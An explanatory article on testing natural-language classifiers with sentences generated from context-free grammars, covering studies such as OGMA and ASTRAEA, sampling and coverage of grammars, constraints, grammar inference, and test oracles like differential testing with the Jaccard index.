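# Grammar-based test generation for natural-language classifiers

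## Testing a text classifier with sentences from a grammar

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one or more labels from a fixed list: spam or not spam, positive or negative, sport or politics. Most classifiers learn the task from examples that people have labelled. In grammar-based test generation, a tester writes a small formal grammar, a computer produces sentences from it, often thousands, and the tester looks for those the classifier mislabels.

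Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a message to an automated emergency service. The sender says their house is on fire, asks for help in Sebastopol, California, and warns that "a huge forest fire" is approaching the town. A commercial classifier from Rosette returned five labels, none of which indicates an emergency: Hobbies and Interests, Science, Arts and Entertainment, Home and Garden, and Religion and Spirituality.

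Part of the trouble is the list of labels. Rosette sorts text into a taxonomy from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and a scheme for advertisers has no obvious place for emergencies. "Home and Garden" is even defensible for a burning house. "Religion and Spirituality" is just wrong. So before anyone can count errors, someone has to decide what an error is, and that turns out to be one of the harder parts of the method. (The message is only an illustration. None of the six grammars in the study could produce it; they yield sentences more like "the monkey shot Bob".)

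### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples on which it returns the label that people gave. They measure accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. These mostly come from the same source as the training examples, such as one review site or one news archive. If no text from that source mentions a house fire, the accuracy figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles house fires. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay argue for automated testing on the grounds that users will send a deployed classifier plenty of text unlike anything in the available datasets.

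A classifier can become more accurate on a dataset yet less consistent on text very close to it. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared successive versions of classifiers from the BERT family, language models that remain standard for this work, on labelled examples and slightly altered copies. On one task, judging the logical relation between two sentences, retraining raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.73. They then added extra spaces, which should not affect the answer, to the 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version kept its label on 69% of them and the new version on 45%. Because both versions had classified the original examples correctly, the drop is hard to attribute to ordinary mistakes. It was one of 16 such regressions among 81 comparisons in a pilot.

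Targeted tests of this sort are called behavioural testing, and *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) treats them as an established complement to a single accuracy number. Altering existing examples requires a collection to start from, and the altered copies stay close to it, whereas a grammar needs no collection.

### The grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines which sentences a program can generate. Each rule, or production rule, lists the alternatives that may replace one symbol. A terminal is a word or phrase that no rule rewrites. Generation begins with a start symbol and ends when only terminals remain. "Context-free" means that a symbol has the same alternatives regardless of what surrounds it.

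Udeshi and Chattopadhyay explain their method with the grammar below. Vertical bars separate alternatives, and quotation marks enclose terminals.

```
S   (sentence)              → NP VP
NP  (noun phrase)           → "John" | "Mary" | "Bob" | Det N | Det N PP
VP  (verb phrase)           → V NP | V NP PP
PP  (prepositional phrase)  → P NP
Det (determiner)            → "a" | "an" | "the" | "my"
N   (noun)                  → "dog" | "cat" | "cookie" | "park"
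V   (verb)                  → "saw" | "ate"
P   (preposition)           → "in" | "on" | "by" | "with" | "the"
```

The symbols are linguists' abbreviations, spelled out in parentheses. A determiner is a word like "my" or "the". The last rule presumably includes "the" by mistake, since "the" isn't a preposition. Including it lets the grammar produce "Mary saw my dog the Bob".

To get "Mary saw my dog", start with S and replace it by NP VP. Replace the NP by "Mary" and the VP by V NP. The V becomes "saw", the second NP becomes Det N, and those two become "my" and "dog". A derivation tree records these choices:

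```
S
├── NP ── "Mary"
└── VP
    ├── V ── "saw"
    └── NP
        ├── Det ── "my"
        └── N ── "dog"
```

Even this small grammar can generate 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 96 sentences by changing only the words and keeping the shape of the tree fixed. It can generate 722 sentences without prepositional phrases, and infinitely many with them, because a PP contains an NP, which may contain another PP. Many of these sentences are bad English. For example, the choice of determiner doesn't affect the choice of noun, so the grammar produces "an dog" as readily as "a dog".

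Random generation produces sentences by choosing among the grammar's alternatives at random, without using the results of earlier tests. Every output still follows the grammar, so this grammar produces sentences like "Bob ate the cookie" and never strings of random characters. This makes random generation a stronger competitor to more sophisticated methods than its name may suggest.

It also doesn't treat all sentences alike. Suppose the program picks each alternative within a rule with equal probability. Then the chance of "Mary saw Bob" is

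$$\frac15 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac15 = \frac1{100},$$

while "Mary saw my dog" needs two further choices with four options each and has a chance of 1 in 1,600. Short sentences come up again and again, which is a good reason to count only distinct sentences when reporting results.

### From parsers to classifiers

Drawing random sentences from a grammar is about as old as computational linguistics. In *Random Generation of English Sentences*, Yngve (1961) wrote 77 rules that could produce the first ten sentences of a children's book about a little train, and had a computer generate random sentences from them. He wanted to test the grammar itself. The first run exposed a mistake in one of the rules. After fixing it, he printed 100 sentences, mostly grammatical and mostly nonsense, including "When he is oiled, he is polished". Yngve chose not to treat that kind of nonsense as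 a defect because it breaks a restriction on meaning, which he considered outside the scope of a grammar.

A decade later, Purdom (1972) applied the technique to software in *A sentence generator for testing parsers*. A parser is a program that works out how a grammar derives a given text, and every compiler has one. Purdom's algorithm takes a context-free grammar and produces a small set of short sentences that together use every production rule at least once. If the parser rejects one of them, either the parser has a bug or the grammar doesn't describe the language its writer intended. Later researchers, including Godefroid, Kiezun and Levin in 2008 and Holler, Herzig and Zeller in 2012, used grammars for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of generated input to try to make it fail.

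A learned classifier is harder to test with generated sentences than a parser is, for two reasons. First, the tester often can't tell whether the output is wrong. A correct parser must accept every sentence of its grammar, and no program should crash on valid input, so those failures are easy to recognize. But "the monkey shot Bob" has no clearly correct topic. Second, Purdom's method of using each grammar rule once covers much less of a classifier's behavior. A parser generally handles "dog" and "cat" by the same rule, so one sentence per rule is informative. A classifier has learned something separate about each word and about many combinations of words, and one sentence per rule would leave nearly all of that untested.

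Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, made the transfer with a tool they named OGMA. They tested the topic classifiers of three companies, Rosette, uClassify and Aylien, with only the access a paying user has, sending text and receiving labels. They chose these three because all use the advertising bureau's taxonomy, so the labels from any two can be compared. They compared only the broadest tier of labels ("Automotive" rather than "Budget Cars") and took at most five labels per sentence. They left out Google's and Amazon's topic classifiers because those shared no standard taxonomy with the others, but they compared Google's sentiment service with Rosette's in a side experiment. For the main experiments they wrote six grammars, all similar to the one above, and ran up to 2,000 iterations at a time.

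The second main study, from the same group, was *ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020). It used grammars to look for unfair treatment by checking whether a system's answer changed when the only change in the sentence was a person's gender, race, religion or occupation. It tested 18 systems on three language tasks.

| Task | What the system does | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | Finds which words refer to the same person or thing | 3 |
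| Masked language modelling | Fills in a blank in a sentence | 4 |
| Sentiment analysis | Labels a text positive, negative or neutral | 11 |

Only the sentiment systems are text classifiers in the ordinary sense. They range from rule-based scorers to Google's commercial service, and include five models that Soremekun and colleagues trained. In their opening example, Google's service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7, clearly negative, and "The cleaner feels enraged" at +0.6.

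Both studies tested the systems of their time. Later work has used large language models, both as systems to test and as tools for writing tests. In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) ran ASTRAEA-style tests on GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 as a baseline for their own method, and criticized the grammar's sentences for lacking variety. However, they judged the tone of free-form replies rather than checking labels. *AutoTestForge* (2025) uses language models to write the sentence structures and templates that were written by hand for OGMA and ASTRAEA.

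### Failures, faults and the robustness property

A test oracle determines whether the classifier's output on a test is wrong. The human labels in a collected dataset serve as its oracle, but generated sentences usually have no labels. OGMA's oracle compares two classifiers that do the same job and reports an error when they disagree strongly. ASTRAEA's fairness oracle compares one system's answers to sentences that should get the same answer, such as one about the CEO and one about the cleaner.

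A failing test is a sentence, or a pair of sentences, on which the oracle reports an error. A fault is an underlying weakness of the classifier, and one fault may cause many failing tests. For example, one of OGMA's grammars contains the noun "lemur". If a classifier made an error on every sentence containing that word, the grammar could generate endless failing tests from that one fault. As Udeshi and Chattopadhyay note, the cause often lies in the training data rather than the code, so a debugger is not much help.

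The failure rate is the share of distinct generated tests that fail. Both studies rely on it to compare generation methods. Because it counts failing tests, not distinct faults, a method with a high failure rate may have found many faults or the same fault many times.

The robustness property makes it possible to do better than random generation. It is the assumption that a small change to the input seldom changes a well-trained classifier's output much. If $f$ is the classifier and $I'$ is a slightly altered version of the input $I$, then $f(I') \approx f(I)$ in most cases. A failing sentence should therefore have similar sentences that also fail. If the classifier gets "Mary saw my dog" wrong, "Mary saw my cat" is a better next test than a new random sentence. Directed search is generation that uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, whether in this way or another.

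Only experiments can show how far the assumption holds. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the retrained model changed its label on more than half of the sentences when the only alteration was extra spaces, even though its accuracy had much improved. OGMA doesn't need a fully robust classifier, since its search only has to find failures more often near other failures than elsewhere. Whether it does depends on the classifier and on the kind of small change the search makes.

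### What the tester does, in order

The two studies differ in their details, but a tester who wanted to follow them would go through roughly these steps:

1. Write a grammar for the kind of text in question, with several alternative words in most rules, and read a sample of the output. For a fairness test, mark the symbols that stand for a sensitive attribute, such as the rule that lists occupations.
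2. Choose the oracle. This means finding a second classifier with the same set of labels, or stating which changes to a sentence should leave the answer alone, or writing the grammar so that the right answer is known in advance.
3. Generate sentences and run them through the classifier. OGMA needs only one random sentence to begin from. ASTRAEA starts with a whole phase of random generation.
4. Use the results to steer further generation towards failures.
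5. Check that the failures are real errors, and group them by probable cause.
6. Compare the failure rate with that of random generation from the same grammar, and with what other sources of test sentences turn up.
7. Add failing sentences, or new ones built around the words that caused trouble, to the training data with correct labels. Then retrain and test again, preferably also on sentences that the grammar could not have produced.

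## Writing the grammar and controlling what it produces

The grammar about John, Mary and the dog covers English sentences in general, and not very well. To check a particular classifier, a tester writes something narrower. Here is a small grammar for a sentiment test, in the style of ASTRAEA's and built around three of its test sentences:

```
Sentence   → Person "feels" Emotion
           | Person "made me feel" Emotion
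           | "I saw" Person Place
Person     → Occupation | Name
Occupation → "the CEO" | "the cleaner" | "the farmer"
Name       → "Tia" | "Mark"
Emotion    → Negative | Positive
Negative   → "enraged" | "disappointed"
Positive   → "happy" | "relieved"
Place      → "in the market" | "at the station"
```

The top rule contains the sentence structures, and most of the others are word lists. The feature under test has its own symbol. To test whether sentiment depends on occupation, the program restricts Person to Occupation, generates a sentence, and then swaps only the occupation. There are ten ways to fill in everything except the person (four emotions in each of two structures, plus two places), so five people give 50 sentences. Three occupations make three pairs in each of the ten contexts, or 30 pairs. The two names, which ASTRAEA uses to test for racial bias, give another ten pairs.

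Splitting Emotion into Negative and Positive also gives the tester expected labels. If the derivation tree contains Negative, the sentence should be negative, so nobody has to label it by hand. Sentences with the "I saw" structure should be neutral whoever the person is. Soremekun and colleagues found that one system they tested labelled "I saw Tia in the market" negative and the same sentence about Mark neutral.

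Separate symbols can also prevent ungrammatical combinations of words. ASTRAEA's grammar for coreference resolution has two symbols for the main verb. One yields "told", followed by "that" and a clause such as "the document was signed". The other yields "asked", followed by "about" and an activity such as "swimming". With a single verb symbol, the grammar would also produce "asked that swimming". OGMA's terminals are single words, while many of ASTRAEA's are whole phrases like "was passing by", which produce better English but fewer combinations.

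Soremekun and colleagues wrote four grammars by hand:

| Grammar | Production rules | Terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, correct answer unknown | 16 | 103 |
| Coreference, correct answer known | 16 | 92 |
| Masked language modelling | 11 | 87 |
| Sentiment analysis | 48 | 237 |

One computer science graduate student wrote the initial grammar in 30 to 45 minutes, and adapting it took another 10 to 15 minutes per task because the tasks overlap. So the cost is low, at least for short sentences with a fixed set of structures. (They call a grammar "unambiguous" if it comes with correct answers. In formal language theory the word means something else, namely that no sentence has two derivation trees.)

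### Counting the sentences

It is worth counting what a grammar can produce before running it, because the count shows how much variety there is to draw on. In the example grammar from the previous section, a noun phrase without a prepositional phrase is one of three names or a determiner with a noun, which makes 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 possibilities. A sentence is a noun phrase, one of two verbs, and another noun phrase:

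$$19 \times 2 \times 19 = 722.$$

Now let each noun phrase take one prepositional phrase, as in "my dog in the park". There are 16 ways to choose the determiner and noun, 5 prepositions, and 19 simple noun phrases to follow the preposition, so this adds 16 × 5 × 19 = 1,520 noun phrases to the original 19. That gives

$$1{,}539 \times 2 \times 1{,}539 = 4{,}737{,}042$$

sentences. In general, if $N_k$ is the number of noun phrases with prepositional phrases nested at most $k$ deep, then $N_{k+1} = 19 + 80\,N_k$. Each extra level multiplies the noun phrases by about 80 and the sentences by about 6,400. Two levels already allow about 30 billion sentences.

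These figures leave out the alternative V NP PP, which attaches a prepositional phrase to the verb. Including it gives some sentences more than one derivation tree, so the number of trees no longer equals the number of sentences. "Mary saw my dog in the park" has one tree in which the dog is in the park and another in which the seeing happened there. OGMA's Grammar A can produce Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" in three ways because it has another rule for attaching the phrase. A classifier receives the same words whichever tree produced them, so a tester should remove duplicates by comparing text rather than trees.

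A grammar that generates many sentences doesn't guarantee varied tests if the generator can reach only some of them. OGMA changes one word at a time and never changes the shape of the tree, so its variety depends on how many alternatives each word has. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay tried a grammar in which every word has only one possible substitute, such as "John" for "Mary" or "man" for "cat". Its rules allow unlimited nesting, so it generates infinitely many sentences, but a sentence of $k$ words has only $2^k$ variants of the same shape. That is 8 for "John saw Mary" and 32 for "the man saw a cat". Over 100 iterations, only about half of the inputs were distinct (49% to 52%, depending on the pair of classifiers), compared with about 96% for the six main grammars. The gap is larger than it looks, because the 96% evidently comes from runs of 2,000 iterations, which left much more room for repetition.

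So a tester who plans to use this kind of search should put many words in each list and avoid starting from a very short sentence.

### Controlling which sentences come up

Giving the alternatives of each rule equal chances favours short sentences. "Mary" comes up as a noun phrase with probability 1/5, and "my dog" with probability 1/80. The grammar can produce infinitely many sentences, but the 18 of the form "Mary saw Bob" make up 18% of all draws.

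Rule probabilities also determine how long the sentences are. Let $n$ be the mean length of a noun phrase in words. A prepositional phrase adds one word to a noun phrase, so its mean length is $1 + n$. Three of the five alternatives for a noun phrase are one word long, one is two words long, and one is two words plus a prepositional phrase:

$$n = \tfrac35 \cdot 1 + \tfrac15 \cdot 2 + \tfrac15\,(2 + 1 + n), \qquad \text{so } n = 2.$$

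A sentence has a noun phrase, a verb, another noun phrase, and half of the time a prepositional phrase attached to the verb:

$$2 + 1 + 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 6.5 \text{ words.}$$

The tester can change this by giving the alternatives different probabilities, or by setting a depth limit, beyond which the program may no longer choose alternatives that lead to more nesting. The same calculation gives the results:

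| How the program chooses | Mean length in words | Share of draws with three words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all alternatives | 6.5 | 18% |
| Equal chances, but no prepositional phrase inside another | 5.8 | 18% |
| "Det N PP" half of the time, the rest of that rule equally | 12.1 | 7% |
| No prepositional phrases, equal chances | 3.5 | 56% |
| No prepositional phrases, all 722 sentences equally likely | 4.7 | 2.5% |

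As the fourth row shows, someone who switches off prepositional phrases to get simpler sentences, and changes nothing else, will unintentionally draw more than half of the output from the same 18 sentences.

The program produces the last row by choosing each alternative in proportion to the number of phrases it leads to. Each name leads to 1 phrase and Det N leads to 16, so the program picks each name with probability 1/19 and Det N with probability 16/19. "My dog" then has probability 16/19 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/19, the same as "Mary".

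Even sampling works less well once the grammar nests. If each noun phrase can have at most one prepositional phrase, the grammar produces 4.7 million sentences, and 97.5% of them have two prepositional phrases, the maximum, so an even sample contains almost no short sentences. *Random Grammar-based Testing for Covering All Non-Terminals* (Dreyfus, Héam and Kouchnarenko, 2013) describes the standard remedy of fixing the size first. For each symbol, the program counts the derivation trees of every size up to the target size, using the counts for smaller trees to compute those for larger ones. It then picks each alternative in proportion to its count, and divides the remaining size among the new symbols in the same way. Every tree of the chosen size is then equally likely, and the tester decides how many tests to run at each size.

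A cruder way to set probabilities is to list an alternative more than once. OGMA's Grammar A lists "an" and "my" twice in its determiner rule, perhaps by accident. A program that gives every listed item the same chance will choose each of them twice as often as "a" or "the".

Uniform sampling isn't obviously the right goal for a tester. If users mostly send short messages, a generator that favours short sentences may be closer to the input the classifier will receive. Choosing the distribution deliberately and reporting it matters more than whether it is uniform, since any failure rate is an average over that distribution.

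### What has been covered

Random sampling leaves open whether the tests have used everything in the grammar. Suppose a random sentence contains some element with probability $p$. Then $N$ independent sentences include it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Dreyfus and colleagues use this formula to measure how well a set of random tests covers a grammar, setting $p$ to the probability of the least likely element. The result is an upper bound, because covering the rarest element doesn't guarantee covering all the others.

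One goal is to cover every non-terminal, meaning every symbol that a rule rewrites. This is easy for the example grammar. Its rarest non-terminal, PP, appears in 68% of random sentences, so the probability that five sentences all miss it is $0.32^5$, or 0.3%. Covering every word takes somewhat more sentences. The rarest words are the prepositions, each of which appears in about 20% of sentences, so 21 sentences include any given preposition with 99% probability. For grammars with rarer elements, Dreyfus and colleagues have the program pick an element first and then generate a sentence that must contain it. They choose the picking probabilities to maximize the chance of covering the element least likely to appear.

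Terminal coverage guarantees that each word appears in at least one test input, but not that "Mary" appears both as the one who saw and as the one who was seen. The $k$-path coverage criterion addresses this by considering downward paths in the derivation tree. *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage* (Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, 2022) defines $k = 1$ as requiring every symbol to appear, $k = 2$ as requiring every symbol to appear under each of its possible parents, and so on.

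In the example grammar, NP can occur under S (as the subject), under VP (as the object) and under PP. With $k = 2$, the tests must include a noun phrase in each of these places, but any noun phrase will do. With $k = 3$, they must include the paths S–NP–"Mary", VP–NP–"Mary" and PP–NP–"Mary", so "Mary" is tested in all three positions. The same guarantee for "dog" requires $k = 4$, because the grammar has the symbol N between the word and its noun phrase. What a given $k$ guarantees therefore depends on how the grammar's rules are written, even when different rules describe the same sentences.

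*Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025), a paper about testing network protocols, treats k-path coverage of ordinary inputs as a solved problem. It applies k-path coverage to the alternatives in grammar rules, with $k = 2$ covering all consecutive pairs of them.

The more serious limitation for classifiers is that paths only run up and down the tree. "Cookie" and "ate" sit on different branches in "the cookie ate Mary", so no value of $k$ requires them to appear in the same sentence. To cover combinations across branches, a tester can require every pair of words from different positions in a sentence structure to appear together in at least one sentence. For example, sentences like "the dog saw my cat" have two determiners, two nouns and a verb. With four choices for each determiner and noun and two for the verb, there are 512 possible sentences, but 16 well-chosen ones contain every pair.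 Sixteen is the minimum, since the first determiner and noun alone make 16 pairs. Covering every pair doesn't guarantee covering every triple, so the 16 sentences may miss a failure that occurs only when "cookie", "ate" and "my" appear together.

The evidence that path coverage finds more errors comes from ordinary programs. Havrikov and Zeller, in *Systematically Covering Input Structure*, report significantly higher code coverage than earlier generators, and Havrikov and colleagues evaluated their methods on software that processes JSON, CSV, URLs and Markdown. Path coverage makes sense for such programs because they often have separate code for separate input features. One of their examples is a method that runs whenever an expression contains both "+" and "*". A neural classifier runs more or less the same code on every sentence, so these results don't transfer directly. For a classifier,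 coverage is better treated as a record of what the tester tried, and a directed search covers less of the grammar.

### Keeping out "an dog"

The simplest fix for "an dog" in the example grammar is to delete "an", because all four nouns begin with a consonant. This cuts the number of simple sentences from 722 to 450 (15 × 2 × 15), so 38% of the original sentences had the mistake.

Grammar A needs more work because it has one noun beginning with a vowel, "elephant". With the duplicates in its determiner rule counted, nearly a third of its determiner–noun pairs have the wrong article. The remedy is the one ASTRAEA uses for "told that" and "asked about", which is to split the symbols:

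```
NP   → Det1 N1 | Det2 N2
Det1 → "a" | "the" | "my"
N1   → "man" | "dog" | "cat" | "telescope" | ...
Det2 → "an" | "the" | "my"
N2   → "elephant"
```

(The names and prepositional phrases are left out here.) The split has two side effects. If both alternatives are equally likely, "elephant" turns up as often as the other eight nouns together, so the rule needs weights of 8 to 1. And a search like OGMA's, which replaces a word only with another from the same rule, can no longer get from "my dog" to "my elephant" in one step. Every split improves the English but leaves fewer sentences one step away from each other. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay show this with a variant of the example grammar in which three further names have their own symbol. "Frank saw my dog" and "Mary saw my dog" then don't count as similar, although they obviously are to any reader.

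Some requirements would take many splits. Suppose the subject and object must differ, to rule out "Mary saw Mary". The grammar generates the subject and object independently, so the tester would have to write a separate rule for each of the 19 noun phrases. It's easier to keep the grammar as it is and add a constraint, a condition that the finished sentence must meet.

For short sentences, the program can generate sentences at random, check them and discard the invalid ones. About 27% of random sentences from the example grammar contain "an". If those are discarded, the program needs about 1.4 draws per usable sentence, which is negligible extra work. Special tools become worthwhile when valid inputs are so rare that nearly every draw would be wasted, which happens more often with program inputs than with sentences.

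ISLa lets its user add logical constraints to a context-free grammar, and a solver looks for inputs that satisfy them. *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* (Steinhöfel, 2022) gives the example of a plain-text markup language in which a title needs a sufficiently long underline. A grammar would have to produce the title and its underline together, character by character, whereas a constraint can compare the two lengths. If the constraint language can't express a condition, the user can program a check and use it inside a constraint. Such a check would be the natural way to test whether a sentence is grammatical English.

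Fandango approaches the same problem with an evolutionary search, repeatedly altering and recombining the candidates that come closest to meeting the constraints. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) introduces a much faster version, FANDANGO-RS, and reports that it solves constraints about a million times faster than ISLa. The paper applies FANDANGO-RS to compiler testing, with constraints for the C language.

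Constraint solvers can also take a lot of work to set up. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) describes an attempt to use ISLa on MLIR, a framework for building compilers. Writing a grammar and constraints for just 25 operations required deep knowledge of both MLIR and ISLa, and a graduate student spent several more days debugging the constraints. With the constraints on, ISLa produced only inputs containing the operation that does nothing, and the researchers had to switch them off to get the other 24. They were making the case for their own competing tool, so they had little reason to persevere, but the work still took far longer than ASTRAEA's 30 to 45 minutes. A tester of classifiers should try splitting symbols first, then discarding bad sentences, and turn to a solver only if both fail.

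### Getting a grammar without writing one

The grammar is the main manual input, so people have tried to automate writing it. Most of this work infers grammars for program inputs. Arefin, Rahman and Csallner's tool NatGI, for instance, starts from a few valid programs in an unknown language and a parser that accepts or rejects any text. It groups neighbouring symbols into a candidate unit, swaps the unit with other parts of the programs, and keeps it if the parser accepts the results. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes many of the units, and a smaller model gives the symbols readable names.

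In *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025), they score the inferred grammars on precision, the share of generated strings that the parser accepts, and recall, the share of valid programs that the inferred grammar covers. Averages for the three large languages, Lua, C and MySQL, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combines both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatGI | 50% | 72% | 57% |
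| TreeVada, the best earlier tool | 72% | 21% | 32% |
| Language model alone, from one example program | 22% | 40% | 13% |

NatGI's higher F1 comes entirely from recall. Half of the strings its grammars generate are invalid, compared with 28% for TreeVada, and this may matter more than recall to someone generating tests. On the ten small languages, NatGI's F1 was slightly lower than TreeVada's, at 82% compared with 87%.

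Even these figures may overstate the quality of the inferred grammars. *How Good are Input Grammar Miners* (2026) evaluates such tools with k-path coverage, so that the test strings include more combinations of grammar elements. Precision and recall can then drop a lot. For a small version of C, the precision of one tool's grammar was 75% at $k = 1$ and 46% at a greater depth.

A more basic obstacle is that this kind of inference depends on a parser that rejects invalid input. A text classifier returns a label for any text, even "an dog the", so it can't guide the inference. Someone would have to supply a separate check for what counts as English.

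For natural language, the best recent evidence comes from *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (Lam, 2026). Lam asked two OpenAI models, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4, to write grammars for 50 Cantonese sentences. GPT-5.4 also wrote grammars for English versions of the sentences, as a comparison. Linguists use this kind of grammar to analyse sentences, and it is much richer than a context-free grammar. For example, it records the subject and object of each verb. Lam checked whether each rule was formally correct and scored the whole grammar's analysis from 1 (bad) to 4 (excellent).

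| Model and input | Language | Correct rules | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, sentence only | Cantonese | 72% | 1.70 |
| GPT-5.4, sentence only | Cantonese | 84% | 2.26 |
| GPT-5.4, sentence only | English | 91% | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.4, given the correct analysis | Cantonese | 90% | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4, given the correct analysis | English | 92% | 2.88 |

Most individual rules were fine, but the grammars often didn't work. 34% of GPT-5.4's grammars were rated bad and 40% good or excellent when it was given only the Cantonese sentence. When one grammar had to handle three sentences of increasing difficulty, only one of the ten that GPT-5.4 wrote from sentences alone was good, and none was excellent. Lam says the main difficulty is coordinating rules that affect each other. In 42% of the weaker model's grammars, information about what a verb can combine with was missing or wrong, the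 same problem as with "told that" and "asked about".

It is unclear how much this should worry a tester. I expect language models to do better on test grammars, because a test grammar doesn't need to analyse anything and its formalism is far simpler than Lam's. Lam's experiments don't measure that, however.

The possible saving is also small, because writing a grammar of ASTRAEA's size takes under an hour, and most of the thinking goes into deciding which feature to isolate and which words may replace each other. A language model can help most with the word lists, which are tedious to write and easy to check. The tester should print and read a hundred or so random sentences before sending any to the classifier, whoever wrote the rules. Yngve found the mistake in his grammar this way, and reading a hundred sentences of this length takes a few minutes.

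## Deciding when the classifier's answer is wrong

A grammar can supply far more sentences than anyone will label by hand. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, considered classifiers that only their user can judge, such as a personal mail filter. Based on earlier work on spreadsheets, they expected users to judge perhaps fewer than ten tests. When there are thousands of sentences, a program has to judge the classifier's answers, usually without the correct labels to compare them with.

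A test generator can check the classifier's answer by comparing it with a second classifier's, by making a change to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, or by using a grammar written so that the correct answer is known. All of these oracles miss some errors and can raise false alarms, which are tests that fail even though the classifier was correct.

### Comparing two classifiers

Comparing two classifiers that do the same job is called differential testing. OGMA measures agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of labels in either set:

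$$JI(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A test fails if the index is below a threshold $J$, which the tester chooses. Suppose two services each return five labels for "the monkey shot Bob", two of which match. They return eight different labels between them, so the index is 2/8 = 0.25. The test fails at $J = 0.3$ and passes at $J = 0.15$.

With five labels on each side, the index has only six possible values:

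| Labels shared | Jaccard index | Counts as an error if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/10 = 0 | J is above 0 |
| 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | J is above 0.11 |
| 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | J is above 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | J is above 0.43 |
| 4 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | J is above 0.67 |
| 5 | 5/5 = 1 | never |

A threshold of $J = 0.15$ means "at most one shared label", and any threshold up to 0.11 means "no shared label". Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 are equivalent.

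This explains an odd pattern in an experiment where Udeshi and Chattopadhyay varied $J$ for Grammar A. Averaged over the three pairs of services, 4% of random sentences failed at $J = 0.05$, 24% at 0.15, 62% at 0.3, 69% at 0.4 and 96% at 0.45. The last jump occurs because 3/7 lies between 0.4 and 0.45. No possible value lies between 0.45 and 0.6, and the failure rate stayed between 93% and 96% over that range. The gap between 62% and 69% may be chance, or it may come from shorter lists of labels, which allow other values such as 1/3. It is easier to decide how many shared labels are too few and calculate $J$ from that than to choose $J$ by trial and error.

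Udeshi and Chattopadhyay recommend a low threshold when the two classifiers are expected to differ somewhat, and a high one for safety-critical uses. They used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. For Grammar C, a sentence counted as an error for the two pairs that included Aylien only if the services shared no label, while for Grammar A, a sentence could count as an error for Rosette and uClassify even if they shared two labels. An average over these experiments therefore mixes different definitions of an error. The threshold also affects how much directed search gains over random generation.

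The index behaves oddly when a service returns few labels or none. Each service returns at most five. If one returns a single label and the other returns five, the index is at most 1/5, so the test fails at $J = 0.3$ even if the single label is on the longer list. If both return nothing, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay define the index as 1, and the test passes. If only one returns nothing, the index is 0 and the test fails at any threshold. But returning no label may be the best answer to "the monkey shot Bob", in which case the oracle reports an error because only one service answered correctly.

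The index also ignores how strongly a classifier favours each label. For "I shot John with Mary", Udeshi and Chattopadhyay report weights of 0.84 for Society, 0.16 for Arts and Entertainment, and less than one ten-billionth for Sports. Sports still counts as much as Society when the program compares the sets. If the service returns weights, the tester should drop labels below some minimum weight before the comparison.

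For sentiment, each classifier gives one label, so the index is always 0 or 1 and $J$ no longer matters. The result depends instead on the cut-offs between labels. Google's service returns a score from −1 to 1, which Udeshi and Chattopadhyay converted to "negative" at −0.25 or below, "positive" at 0.25 or above, and "neutral" in between. If Rosette returns "positive", a Google score of 0.25 passes and 0.24 fails.

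### Whether disagreement proves an error

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay claim that OGMA produces no false positives, because every failing test captures an error in at least one of the two classifiers. This would follow if each sentence had exactly one correct set of labels, since two different sets couldn't both be correct. But a sentence rarely has only one correct set of topic labels. For example, if a long message has ten defensible labels and each classifier returns five of them, the two sets can have nothing in common without either classifier being wrong.

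Sentences from OGMA's grammars tend to have the opposite problem, in that no topic fits them. The services' developers did confirm that the outputs they saw were errors, which they attributed mainly to a lack of training on this kind of text. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay also acknowledge that the classifiers reportedly perform badly on short texts because they need more context. So a failing test may show only that the service can't handle the kind of text it was given. That is worth knowing before deploying it on short messages, but it is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

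Two classifiers that each guessed five labels at random from a list of 25 would share none 29% of the time and exactly one 46% of the time, so 75% of sentences would fail at $J = 0.15$. In OGMA's main experiments, random sentences failed 71% and 73% of the time for the two pairs that included Aylien, at that threshold or a stricter one. The comparison is rough, since the 75% figure depends on the number of labels and assumes that both services return five. Still, when two services agree about as often as guessers would, we can learn little about a particular sentence from their disagreement on it.

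Differential testing also misses every mistake that the two classifiers share. If a second service had returned the same five labels as Rosette for the message about the house fire, the index would have been 1 and the test would have passed.

Comparing two classifiers misses the mistakes they share, so its usefulness depends on how often their mistakes coincide. Suppose a tester checks spam filter A against filter B, and each is wrong on 10% of sentences. If their mistakes are independent, the filters disagree on 18% of sentences, and the comparison misses only a tenth of A's mistakes. If B is also wrong on half of the sentences that A gets wrong, they disagree on 10%, and the comparison misses half of A's mistakes. Classifiers trained on similar data are likely to be closer to the second case. In both cases, half of the disagreements are B's mistakes, which are false alarms for someone testing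 A.

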